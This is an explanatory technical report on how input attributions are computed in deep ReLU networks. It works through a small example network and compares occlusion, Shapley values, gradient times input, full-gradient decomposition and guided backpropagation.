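# Propagating input contributions backward through a deep ReLU network

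## Why hidden layers make input contributions hard to compute

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "dalmatian". An attribution is a number for each input that measures its share in one output of the network. Many methods compute attributions by working backward from the output to the inputs, one layer at a time. Researchers use attributions to check whether an image classifier relies on the animal or on the carpet behind it. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists some newer uses, including steering a language model's text toward its instructions and finding the parts of a network that carry out a given task.

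Hidden layers are the layers of units between input and output. In a model without them, computing each input's contribution takes one multiplication, and nobody disputes the answer. People disagree about the answer when the model has hidden layers.

### Contribution in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the products, usually with a constant bias b. The contribution of input i is wᵢxᵢ. These contributions add up to the output minus the bias, which belongs to no input. Setting xᵢ to zero would lower the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, whatever the values of the other inputs.

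An input's contribution differs from the output's sensitivity to it, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes. The gradient, the list of the output's derivatives with respect to each input, measures sensitivity, and in a linear model it is the list of weights. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model whose weights are (2, 2). The input (3, −1) gives 6 − 2 = 4, and the input (−1, 3) gives −2 + 6 = 4. The contributions are (6, −2) in the first case and (−2, 6) in the second, but the gradient is (2, 2) both times, so it doesn't show that the positive output comes from a different input in each case.

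Gradients and contributions can even rank the inputs in opposite orders. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, which makes it the better place for the next dollar. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the $115,000 total, and the second only $10,000. Attribution, as used here, means finding these contributions.

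### Hidden units and their gates

A hidden unit first does what a linear model does. It computes a weighted sum of the values that feed it and adds its own bias, and the result is its pre-activation. Then it applies a fixed non-linear function. In the networks treated here that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. In symbols, unit j in layer l has pre-activation

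zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σᵢ aᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ Wᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ + bⱼ⁽ˡ⁾

and sends aⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, zⱼ⁽ˡ⁾) to the next layer, where Wᵢⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is the weight on the connection from unit i.

The ReLU can also be written in a form that is more useful for attribution. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) treats it as the pre-activation multiplied by a gate, which is 1 (open) if the pre-activation is positive and 0 (closed) otherwise. The bias shifts the point at which the gate opens. For example, if the pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ − 4, the gate stays closed until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 4.

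Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) report in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that around half of the hidden units in a freshly initialized network output exactly zero, so closed gates are common. They also point out that the choice of which units are active is the only source of non-linearity. A set of inputs for which all gates stay the same is a linear region, and inside it the network is a linear function plus a constant. That constant comes entirely from the biases, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that it is zero in a network without biases.

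### The example network

The following network is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, a first hidden layer of three units, a second of two, and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- g₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃)
- g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃)
- y = g₁ + g₂

The input to explain is x = (2, 1). In the first hidden layer, the pre-activations are 1, 3 and −1, so h₃ is closed and h = (1, 3, 0). In the second layer, they are −1 + 6 + 0 = 5 and 1 − 3 + 0 = −2, so g₂ is closed and g = (5, 0). The output is y = 5, and the problem is to determine how much of it comes from x₁ and how much from x₂.

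One obstacle is that each input reaches the output along several paths. Each path passes through one unit in every hidden layer, so the total number of paths is the number of inputs multiplied by the width of each hidden layer. The network here has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths, six for each input. The count grows rapidly with depth. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 units, which has about 10²⁸ paths.

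The paths also have opposing effects. In the example network, x₁ raises g₁ through h₂ and lowers it through h₁. Liu and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in a network they had trained to read handwritten digits. One unit in its first hidden layer was strongly active on images of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3". 16,384 paths lead from that unit to the score. Their positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the unit had a big effect on another digit's score, but here they cancelled. Whether such a unit "contributed nothing" depends on how one defines "contributed".

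Without the ReLUs, having many paths would only mean more arithmetic. The example network would still have all twelve paths, but it would reduce to y = −2x₁ + 4x₂. At (2, 1), the output would be 0, with unambiguous contributions of −4 from x₁ and 4 from x₂.

With the ReLUs in place, the output is 5, and two closed gates cause the entire difference. Gates are the harder obstacle because each one depends on all the inputs jointly. The gate of h₃ is open exactly when x₂ is greater than x₁, so the effect of x₂ on the output depends on x₁. The gate of g₂ depends on three hidden units, each of which depends on both inputs.

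At (2, 1), the unit h₃ passes nothing on because x₁ is large. If h₃ were open, it would feed both g₁ and g₂ with positive weights. It is unclear whether x₁'s contribution should include keeping h₃ closed. A method that counts only the signals that flowed leaves this effect out. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) count this omission as a defect, arguing that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information.

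### Removing one input at a time

The procedure that Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1 ignores the inside of the network. It sets one input to zero, runs the network again, and treats the drop in the output as that input's contribution. In a linear model, this gives exactly wᵢxᵢ. The table lists the pre-activations of the example network, with an arrow where a closed gate changes the value to zero.

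| | x = (2, 1) | x₁ set to zero | x₂ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | −1 → 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h₃ | −1 → 0 | 1 | −2 → 0 |
| g₁ | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| g₂ | −2 → 0 | 1 | 0 (closed) |
| y | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Setting only x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting only x₂ to zero lowers it by 3, for a total of 4. Setting both to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, so the individual drops leave one unit of output unexplained.

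Changes in the gates account for the missing amount. Setting x₂ to zero changes no gates, because g₂ only just reaches its threshold and stays closed. Setting x₁ to zero closes h₁ and opens h₃ and g₂. The unit g₁ loses 2, but g₂ now adds 1, so the output drops by only 1. As x₁ shrinks from 2 to 0 with x₂ held at 1, the output first falls from 5 to 10/3 at x₁ = 1/3. There g₂ opens, and the output then rises to 4. The "contribution" of 1 therefore combines a loss of 5/3 with a later gain of 2/3 in different linear regions.

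The effect of removing an input also depends on the order of removal. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 if x₁ is removed first and by 2 if it is removed after x₂, while removing x₂ lowers it by 3 if x₂ is first and by 4 if it is second.

No other choice of numbers avoids this problem. To match every removal, the two attributions would have to be 1 and 3 and also add up to 5. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 1 groups of inputs one could remove, but only n attributions to match the effects. Ancona and colleagues prove a version of this for the methods they compare, which include Occlusion-1 and four methods based on gradients or backward passes. These methods match the effect of removing every possible group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they all give the same attributions.

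The removal effects are only slightly off in the example network, but they can be much worse. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, consider the logical expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so single removals wrongly suggest that neither value contributes. They instead consider every subset of the inputs and average the effects, which amounts to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. With both values hidden and all four combinations equally likely, the expected result is 3/4. Knowing both values raises it to 1, and each value gets 1/8, half of the difference.

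For the example network, averaging over the two orders of removal assigns 1.5 to x₁ and 3.5 to x₂, and these do add up to 5. But the number of subsets doubles with each added input, so an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the average from a sample. Even removing inputs one at a time requires running the network again for each input, and Ancona and colleagues mention methods of this kind that take hours for one image.

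### Working backward

A backward pass takes far less computation than following each path separately, because it visits each connection only once. The network with 10²⁸ paths has only about 280,000 connections leading to any one output. The difficulty is finding a rule that uses only nearby information at each unit and still gives a sensible total at the inputs.

Landecker and colleagues proposed such a scheme under the name contribution propagation. The idea is recursive: a unit mattered to the output if it mattered to the units it feeds, and those units mattered to the output. Write C(j) for the contribution of unit j to the output and C(i | j) for the fraction of unit j's value that is due to unit i. Then

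C(i) = Σⱼ C(i | j) · C(j)

where the sum runs over all the units j that unit i feeds. The last step of the network is a linear classifier, so the contributions of the top layer are the familiar products of weight and value. The formula turns these into contributions for the layer below, then for the layer below that, and so on until it reaches the inputs. Landecker and colleagues require the fractions at each unit j to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to 1. The second requirement means that every unit hands down exactly what it received, so the total is the same in every layer.

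The result then depends on how the fractions are chosen. Landecker and colleagues worked with an image-recognition network that has no ReLUs. Its layers alternate between units that compare their inputs with a stored pattern and units that output the largest of their inputs. For a maximum, the largest input gets the whole share, and ties split it equally. For a pattern comparison, an input gets a larger share the closer it is to the corresponding value in the pattern. The network told photographs of chairs and dalmatians apart with 94% accuracy, and the resulting maps often highlighted the object. The researchers judged by eye that in 5 of 60 test images, the correct answer depended more on the background. That count is small and subjective, but reliance on the background is something an attribution should reveal.

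Earlier work left other types of network to future research, and in a ReLU network a problem appears at the first hidden layer we try to divide. In the example network, y = g₁ + g₂, so g₁ has a contribution of 5 and g₂ has 0. The value of g₁ is the sum of −1 from h₁, 6 from h₂ and 0 from h₃, so the plain fractions are −1/5, 6/5 and 0. They sum to 1, but one is negative and another attributes 120% of g₁ to h₂. The requirement that fractions lie between 0 and 1 fails whenever a weighted sum contains terms of both signs, which is nearly always the case in a trained network.

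One can drop that requirement. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, write the recursion for weighted sums with a bias. The fraction of unit j's contribution passed to unit i is the activation of unit i times the connecting weight, divided by the pre-activation of unit j. In the example network, this passes −1 to h₁ and 6 to h₂. Since h₂ = 2 + 1, two thirds of its 6 go to x₁ and one third to x₂. For h₁ = 2 − 1, the fractions are 2 and −1, so the same oddity recurs.

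Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze are concerned about a related case, in which the pre-activation is negative and dividing by it flips the sign of every term. The terms of g₂ are 1 and −3, which sum to −2, so h₁ gets a fraction of −1/2 even though it increased g₂. This does no harm here because the ReLU outputs 0 for g₂, which leaves no contribution to pass back. They divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, which restores the signs, but the fractions then need not sum to 1.

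Methods largely share the recursion but use different rules for splitting contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the field as "a zoo of recipes", which differ mainly in how they handle mixed signs and closed gates. The simplest method keeps every gate as the forward pass set it and multiplies each input by its gradient. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet change the gates during the backward pass. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as using the ReLU to counteract negative weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the output as a fixed amount of "relevance" and redistributes it from layer to layer, with various rules for weighting the positive and negative terms. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues) and integrated gradients explain how the output changes from its value at a reference input that represents "nothing present". Another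 position is that there is no single correct solution, because several divisions of the 5 are equally defensible until someone specifies what the numbers are for.

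## Gradient times input and the sum over active paths

Once a ReLU network has processed an input, every gate has a value of 0 or 1. Gradient times input holds those values fixed, which leaves a linear function, and multiplies each input by its coefficient in that function. Ancona and colleagues trace the method to Shrikumar and colleagues, who first proposed it to make attribution maps sharper. A better argument for it is that in a network without biases, the attributions add up exactly to the output, without requiring a choice of splitting rule or reference input.

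### Gates as matrices

Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, give a short derivation. A ReLU layer without biases multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix and then sets some of the results to zero. The second step is also a matrix multiplication. The matrix is diagonal, with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one. If G⁽ˡ⁾ is this gate matrix for layer l, and a⁽ˡ⁾ is the row of values that the layer sends on, then

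a⁽ˡ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ G⁽ˡ⁾

Substituting each layer into the next gives, for two hidden layers and one output,

y = x W⁽¹⁾ G⁽¹⁾ W⁽²⁾ G⁽²⁾ W⁽³⁾

The factors to the right of x multiply out to a single column of coefficients, one for each component of x. The gate matrices depend on x, so the column can change with x, but it is constant within each linear region, and the formula is exact there.

In the example network at (2, 1), h₃ and g₂ are closed, so the gate matrices have diagonals (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0). What remains is

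y = −h₁ + 2h₂ = −(x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂

The coefficients are 1 and 3, so the attributions are 1 × 2 = 2 for x₁ and 3 × 1 = 3 for x₂, which add up to the output of 5. The same gates are open for every input with x₁ > x₂ > 0, so the formula also holds at (10, 1), where the output is 13 and the attributions are 10 and 3.

These coefficients are the gradient. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough change in the input flips no gate, so the gate matrices act as constants in the derivative. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves this in a form that also covers max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so acts as one more matrix of zeros and ones. Convolutions are already linear, so the argument applies to ordinary image classifiers.

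### One layer at a time

Nobody needs to build the full matrix product. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, multiplies it out from the right, so that it only ever stores one column of numbers. For the example network the steps are:

1. The output weights give g₁ and g₂ a signal of 1 each.
2. The gate of g₂ is closed, which leaves (1, 0).
3. Going back through the second layer's weights gives h₁, h₂ and h₃ the signals −1, 2 and 1.
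4. The gate of h₃ is closed, which leaves (−1, 2, 0).
5. Going back through the first layer's weights gives x₁ a signal of −1 + 2 = 1 and x₂ a signal of 1 + 2 = 3.

At step 3, h₃ has a signal of 1 because the output would rise by 1 for every unit increase in h₃. Step 4 removes the signal because h₃ is 0, and a small change in the inputs would not change that.

### The same numbers as a sum over paths

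Although backpropagation doesn't list the paths, its result is a sum over them. By the definition of matrix multiplication, the coefficient of input i in a network with two hidden layers is

Σⱼ Σₖ Wᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ Gⱼ⁽¹⁾ Wⱼₖ⁽²⁾ Gₖ⁽²⁾ Wₖ⁽³⁾

where Gⱼ⁽¹⁾ and Gₖ⁽²⁾ are the gates of unit j in the first hidden layer and unit k in the second. Each pair (j, k) picks out one path from input i to the output. The gates on that path multiply to 1 if all of them are open and to 0 if any is closed. Multiplying by xᵢ and adding over the inputs therefore gives

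y = Σ (input at the start of the path) × (product of the weights on the path)

with the sum running over the active paths only. Each additional hidden layer adds one more index to the sum and changes nothing else, so the result holds at any depth.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separate each term into two factors. The neural path feature is the input multiplied by the gates on the path, and it changes from input to input. The neural path value is the product of the weights, which stays the same once training is over. The output is the inner product of the two lists. For the example network at (2, 1), the full account is:

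| Path | Product of weights | Closed gates | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → g₁ | −1 | none | −2 |
| x₁ → h₂ → g₁ | 2 | none | 4 |
| x₁ → h₃ → g₁ | −1 | h₃ | 0 |
| x₁ → h₁ → g₂ | 1 | g₂ | 0 |
| x₁ → h₂ → g₂ | −1 | g₂ | 0 |
| x₁ → h₃ → g₂ | −2 | h₃, g₂ | 0 |
| x₂ → h₁ → g₁ | 1 | none | 1 |
| x₂ → h₂ → g₁ | 2 | none | 2 |
| x₂ → h₃ → g₁ | 1 | h₃ | 0 |
| x₂ → h₁ → g₂ | −1 | g₂ | 0 |
| x₂ → h₂ → g₂ | −1 | g₂ | 0 |
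| x₂ → h₃ → g₂ | 2 | h₃, g₂ | 0 |

Four of the twelve paths are active. Those from x₁ contribute −2 and 4, and those from x₂ contribute 1 and 2, so summing for each input gives the attributions (2, 3) again.

A closed gate removes every path through its unit. The gate of h₃ removes four paths and the gate of g₂ removes six. Two of these paths run through both units, so together the gates remove eight. If half the gates in each layer of a deep network are open, each hidden layer halves the number of active paths, and twelve layers leave one path in 4,096 active. The digit-reading network with 10²⁸ paths would still have more than 10²⁴ active paths.

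Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove without using paths that the attributions add up to the output. Multiplying all inputs of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number k multiplies every pre-activation, and therefore the output, by k, so f(kx) = k f(x). Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

This proof also shows that gradient times input describes the effect of removing all the inputs, as long as they shrink to zero in proportion. Shrinking them this way flips no gate, because no pre-activation changes sign. As the example input shrinks from (2, 1) to (0, 0), the output falls linearly from 5 to 0, with 2 of the decrease due to x₁ and 3 due to x₂. Because no gate flips along this path, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input agrees with gradient times input in such a network.

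### What depends on the function and what on the weights

An attribution would be suspect if it changed when someone rewrote the network without changing what it computes. Armenta proves that, away from the boundaries between regions, gradient times input gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function in the neighbourhood of an input, even if they have different depths and widths.

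The function a network computes does not determine the amounts on its individual paths. Armenta gives an example of two networks, each with one input and two hidden units. For positive x, the two paths carry x and 2x in one network and 1.5x each in the other. Both networks output 3x, and no experiment on their inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

Something similar happens in the example network. At (1, 2), h₁ is closed and h₃ is open, the reverse of (2, 1). The paths from x₁ now carry 2 and −1, and those from x₂ carry 4 and 2. But the coefficients are still 1 and 3, because the paths through h₃ exactly replace those through h₁. The output is therefore x₁ + 3x₂ on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

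The method gives a different answer on the line itself. At (1, 1), both h₁ and h₃ have pre-activations of exactly zero, so their gates count as closed and only the paths through h₂ remain. Backpropagation then gives coefficients of 2 and 2 and attributions of (2, 2). But the function is smooth at that point, and its true gradient of (1, 3) would give attributions of (1, 3). Both pairs of attributions add up to the output of 4, so checking the total would not catch the error. Armenta points out the same problem with a one-input network. This gap in the theory has little practical effect because inputs that land exactly on a boundary make up a vanishing share of all possible inputs.

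### Biases

A bias adds paths that start at a unit instead of at an input. Suppose g₁ has a bias of −1:

g₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ − 1)

At (2, 1), its pre-activation is now 4 instead of 5. The gate stays open, and the output is 4. The four active paths are unchanged, so the gradient is still (1, 3) and the input contributions are still (2, 3). These add up to 5, one more than the output, and the bias contributes the remaining −1.

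Srinivas and Fleuret turn this into a general identity:

y = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂y/∂bⱼ

To prove it, they treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the bias-free result applies. They call the resulting set of terms the full-gradient decomposition. It is exact and gives one number for every input and one for every bias.

The backward pass can also stop at a hidden layer, as in Grabska-Barwińska's *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020). The output then equals the attributions of that layer's units plus the bias terms from the layers above it. In the biased example, g₁ accounts for the whole output of 4. One layer down, h₁ and h₂ have attributions of −1 and 6, and the bias contributes −1, for the same total. A network with L layers therefore has L + 1 exact decompositions of the same output.

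When a network saturates, the decomposition can assign the entire output to the bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x = 1 and is then flat. At x = 2 the hidden unit is inactive, the output is 1, and the gradient is zero, so the decomposition assigns nothing to the input and the whole output to the output bias, the constant 1. These contributions sum correctly to the output, but someone explaining why the output is 1 and not 0 would probably mention x, and methods with a reference input do assign x a contribution.

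A bias can also change the output by opening or closing its gate, and the decomposition misses this effect. With a bias of −6 instead of −1, the pre-activation of g₁ is −1, both units in the second layer are closed, and the output is 0. Every term is then zero, including the term for the bias that closed the gate. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, also notes that the influence of biases depends on which ReLUs are active.

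Gradient times input has no explicit reference input, but it treats zero as special, so the division between inputs and biases also depends on where an input's scale has its zero. Suppose a different sensor records x₁ as u = x₁ + 1, and the first-layer biases cancel the extra 1. For the same situation, every hidden unit has the same value as before and the output is still 5. But u is 3, so the attributions are now (3, 3), with −1 for the biases. Armenta gives the general formula for such shifts and notes that his invariance result covers only changes inside the network, with the input coordinates fixed.

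### How much the biases matter

The bias terms in a trained network may contribute almost nothing to the output or most of it. Grabska-Barwińska set all biases to zero in more than 20 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and most of the modern ones stopped working. The six exceptions, among them AlexNet and VGG-16, were the only networks that did not use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values with statistics collected during training. Only one of the six lost more than 1% of its accuracy. This is consistent with Srinivas and Fleuret, who count batch normalization statistics as implicit biases and find that they are often much larger than the explicit ones.

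The bias terms can be large in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization. Its score for "gazelle" on one photograph was 18.3, but the attributions in many of its layers had a negative sum, so the biases contributed more than the entire score. Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed the biases and retrained the network to match its original outputs. The network recovered more than 99% of its performance, and the attributions in every layer added up to the new score of 20.2.

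The bias-free version produced more accurate signed attribution maps, but its saliency maps, which show only the size of each attribution, hardly improved. If completeness makes explanations better, both types of map should have clearly improved. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability. The comparison covers one architecture, and the result depends on the type of map, so it seems safer to conclude that completeness does not guarantee a useful map.

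Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map with one number per input can, in general, both stay constant within a linear region and let a reader recover the output from the map and the input. Within a region, describing a network with D inputs takes D weights and one constant, but the map has only D numbers. If the map varies continuously with the weights, some different functions must therefore share a map. This limit doesn't apply to bias-free networks, because their constant is always zero.

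To visualize the decomposition, Srinivas and Fleuret also define FullGrad, a map that combines the terms for a convolutional network. It takes the absolute values of the input attributions and of each channel's bias terms, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, resizes them to match the image and adds them up. It omits the biases of fully connected layers. The resulting values no longer add up to the output, as both Srinivas and Fleuret and the 2024 review note. FullGrad did better than four gradient-based methods in a test that blacks out the pixels a map ranks lowest. However, taking absolute values hurt it in a task that required turning an 8 into a 3 by erasing strokes, where the sign of the evidence matters. Neither result affects the decomposition, which is a mathematical identity.

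### Keeping only some of the active paths

Ruiz and colleagues, like many others, report that maps of gradient times input look noisy in deep networks. One response is to keep the gates unchanged but sum only some of the active paths.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* does this by selecting hidden units. Starting at the last hidden layer, the algorithm multiplies each unit's value by its effect on the score of every class. A softmax converts these products to shares that add up to 1, and the share for the class being explained measures how strongly the unit supports that class. The algorithm keeps up to a set number of top units, dropping any whose share is no larger than one divided by the number of classes. It repeats this for the layer below, counting only effects that pass through the units already selected. The user chooses how many units to keep per layer and how many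 layers to process this way. For the layers below those, the algorithm uses the ordinary gradient.

The paper illustrates the idea with a small network,

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 2) − 1

where a positive output means "positive class". At (1, 4) all three gates are open, and the output is 3. Gradient times input gives −2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, because x₂ adds 4 through one unit and subtracts 4 through the other. The algorithm keeps only the unit that supports the positive class, and so gives −1 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. That is easier to read, and it shows evidence that the full sum hides. It also leaves out a unit that really did lower the output.

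In this report's example network, if a positive output again stands for one of two classes, the algorithm keeps g₁ and h₂ and drops h₁, which lowers g₁. The remaining paths contribute 4 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, for a total of 6, although the output is 5. x₁ now ranks above x₂, whereas x₂ ranks higher in the sum over all active paths, which is (2, 3).

Experiments on image classifiers used two scores, insertion and deletion. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image in order of attribution, and a good map should make the class score rise early. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, which should make the class score fall early, so a lower deletion score is better.

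| Network | Insertion, gradient times input | Insertion, pathwise | Deletion, gradient times input | Deletion, pathwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.142 | 0.239 |

The pathwise method had the best insertion score of seven methods on all three networks, but it never had the best deletion score. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, plain gradient times input had the best deletion score, and the pathwise method was well behind. The researchers suggest that objects fill most of the frame in such small images, so surrounding pixels affect the result.

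Selecting paths also allows separate analyses of one image. For a photograph of a fox, paths through one high-level unit highlighted the eyes, and paths through another highlighted the ears. In a photograph of a mantis that the network classified as a prison, the paths for "prison" led to a background that resembled bars. These examples are hand-picked, but they show a use for which a single total per pixel is too coarse.

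Ruiz and colleagues make a softer selection. For each image, they learn a number between 0 and 1 for every filter and use these numbers to divide the output into a positive part, a negative part and a remainder. The training objective pushes the positive and negative parts apart and the remainder toward zero. The final map leaves out the remainder, so, as with the pathwise method, it is cleaner but no longer sums exactly to the output.

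### What fixed gates leave out

All of these methods treat the gates as fixed, although the inputs determine them. In the example network, x₁ is assigned a contribution of 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1, because g₂ then opens. The path sum has no term for x₁'s role in keeping g₂ closed.

Experimental evidence suggests that gates can hold most of what a network has learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 80.3% accuracy. They then copied its gates into a second network, froze them and trained new weights from a random start, which gave 79.7% accuracy. When the frozen gates came from an untrained network, accuracy was about 67%.

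Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality*, extended the idea by training two networks side by side. The first took the image as input and produced the gates, and the second used those gates to produce the answer. Feeding the second network a constant 1 in place of the image did not reduce accuracy, even though the image could then influence the answer only by opening and closing gates.

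This is the worst case for gradient times input. The experiment used soft gates, with values between 0 and 1, so that training signals could pass through them. If the gates were strictly 0 or 1, the gradient with respect to the image would be zero, and gradient times input would give no pixel any credit, even though the classification depends entirely on the pixels. The full-gradient decomposition would assign the whole output to constants.

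The experiment shows that even when attributions add up exactly to the output, their total does not measure how much the gates contributed. It does not show that the attributions of an ordinary ReLU network are meaningless, because there the inputs supply the signal as well as the gates, and without biases the signal accounts for the whole output.

Defenders of fixed gates can reply that the attributions are exact for the computation the network performed. At (2, 1), it summed −2, 4, 1 and 2 to get 5, and there is no other signal to divide. A gate's role is also hard to express as an amount. The unit h₃ outputs zero whether its pre-activation is −1 or −100, and a small change in x₁ doesn't affect that output. Measuring how much x₁ contributed by keeping a gate closed requires choosing another input at which the gate would be open. Setting x₁ to zero with x₂ at 1 opens g₂, but scaling both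 inputs down together never does.

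## Changing the gates on the way back

Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and rectified gradient produce much less noisy maps than the plain gradient. They change what each ReLU does to the backward signal, mainly by blocking negative signals, and leave the forward pass unchanged.

### Three rules for the ReLU

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used deconvolution to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. They ran the image through the network, set every other unit in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining activation back to the pixels, reversing one operation at a time. They reversed each convolution by applying the same filters flipped, and each max-pooling step by using "switches", a record of which position in each window had held the maximum. At each ReLU, they applied another ReLU to the backward signal.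 They reasoned that a ReLU's output is never negative, so a valid reconstruction of it should not be negative either.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) pointed out that backpropagation treats convolutions and max-pooling the same way deconvolution does, so the two methods differ only at the ReLU.

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a classifier without max-pooling, so they had no switches. Deconvolution gave clear patterns for the lower layers but nothing recognizable for the higher ones. They reasoned that a unit in a higher layer responds to many different images, so the backward pass needs information about the particular image. They supplied this information by restoring the forward gates, and they still blocked negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation being visualized.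 They called the combination guided backpropagation.

Let sⱼ be the backward signal that arrives at unit j from the layer above, and let zⱼ be the unit's pre-activation. The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Signal that unit j passes on |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 1[zⱼ > 0] · sⱼ |
| Deconvolution | 1[sⱼ > 0] · sⱼ |
| Guided backpropagation | 1[zⱼ > 0] · 1[sⱼ > 0] · sⱼ |

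Under all three rules, the signal then travels through the weights to the layer below, exactly as in backpropagation.

### The example network under each rule

The table follows a starting signal of 1 from the output back to the inputs at (2, 1), where h₃ and g₂ are closed.

| Method | Leaving g₁, g₂ | Arriving at h₁, h₂, h₃ | Leaving h₁, h₂, h₃ | At x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (−1, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) | (1, 3) |
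| Deconvolution | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (−2, 4) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (−1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 2) |

Deconvolution gives x₁ a value of −2, although raising x₁ raises the output. The error comes from the two closed units. A signal of 3 passes through h₃, and 2 of that arrived through g₂. No backward signal is negative here, so deconvolution blocks nothing and returns the coefficients the network would have without ReLUs. The result is also the same for every input, because without max-pooling nothing in the backward pass depends on the input.

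Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at h₁, where it blocks the signal of −1 and so removes two active paths. The path from x₁ through h₁ lowered the output, so removing it fits the aim of showing positive evidence. But the path from x₂ through h₁ raised the output, because x₂ lowers h₁ and h₁ lowers g₁. Guided backpropagation therefore misses evidence that works by switching off an inhibiting unit. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), for a pixel to stand out, some path from it to the output must have only open gates and positive derivatives.

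Multiplying by the inputs gives (4, 2) for guided backpropagation, which adds up to 6, and (−4, 4) for deconvolution, which adds up to 0. The output is 5, so neither satisfies completeness.

Guided backpropagation also depends on how the network is wired. At (1, 2), h₃ is open and h₁ is closed, so no open unit has a negative signal to block, and the result is (1, 3). This differs from the result at the earlier point, although the network computes x₁ + 3x₂ at both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists both guided backpropagation and deconvolution as lacking completeness and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance is the independence from wiring that Armenta proved for gradient times input.

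### An input that matters but gets zero

Blocking negative signals can remove an input from the map altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

With x₁ = 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. The gradient with respect to x₂ is −1 over this range. But the signal reaching the unit ReLU(x₂) can never be positive, because the unit's only outgoing weight is −1. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution therefore give x₂ an attribution of zero for every input.

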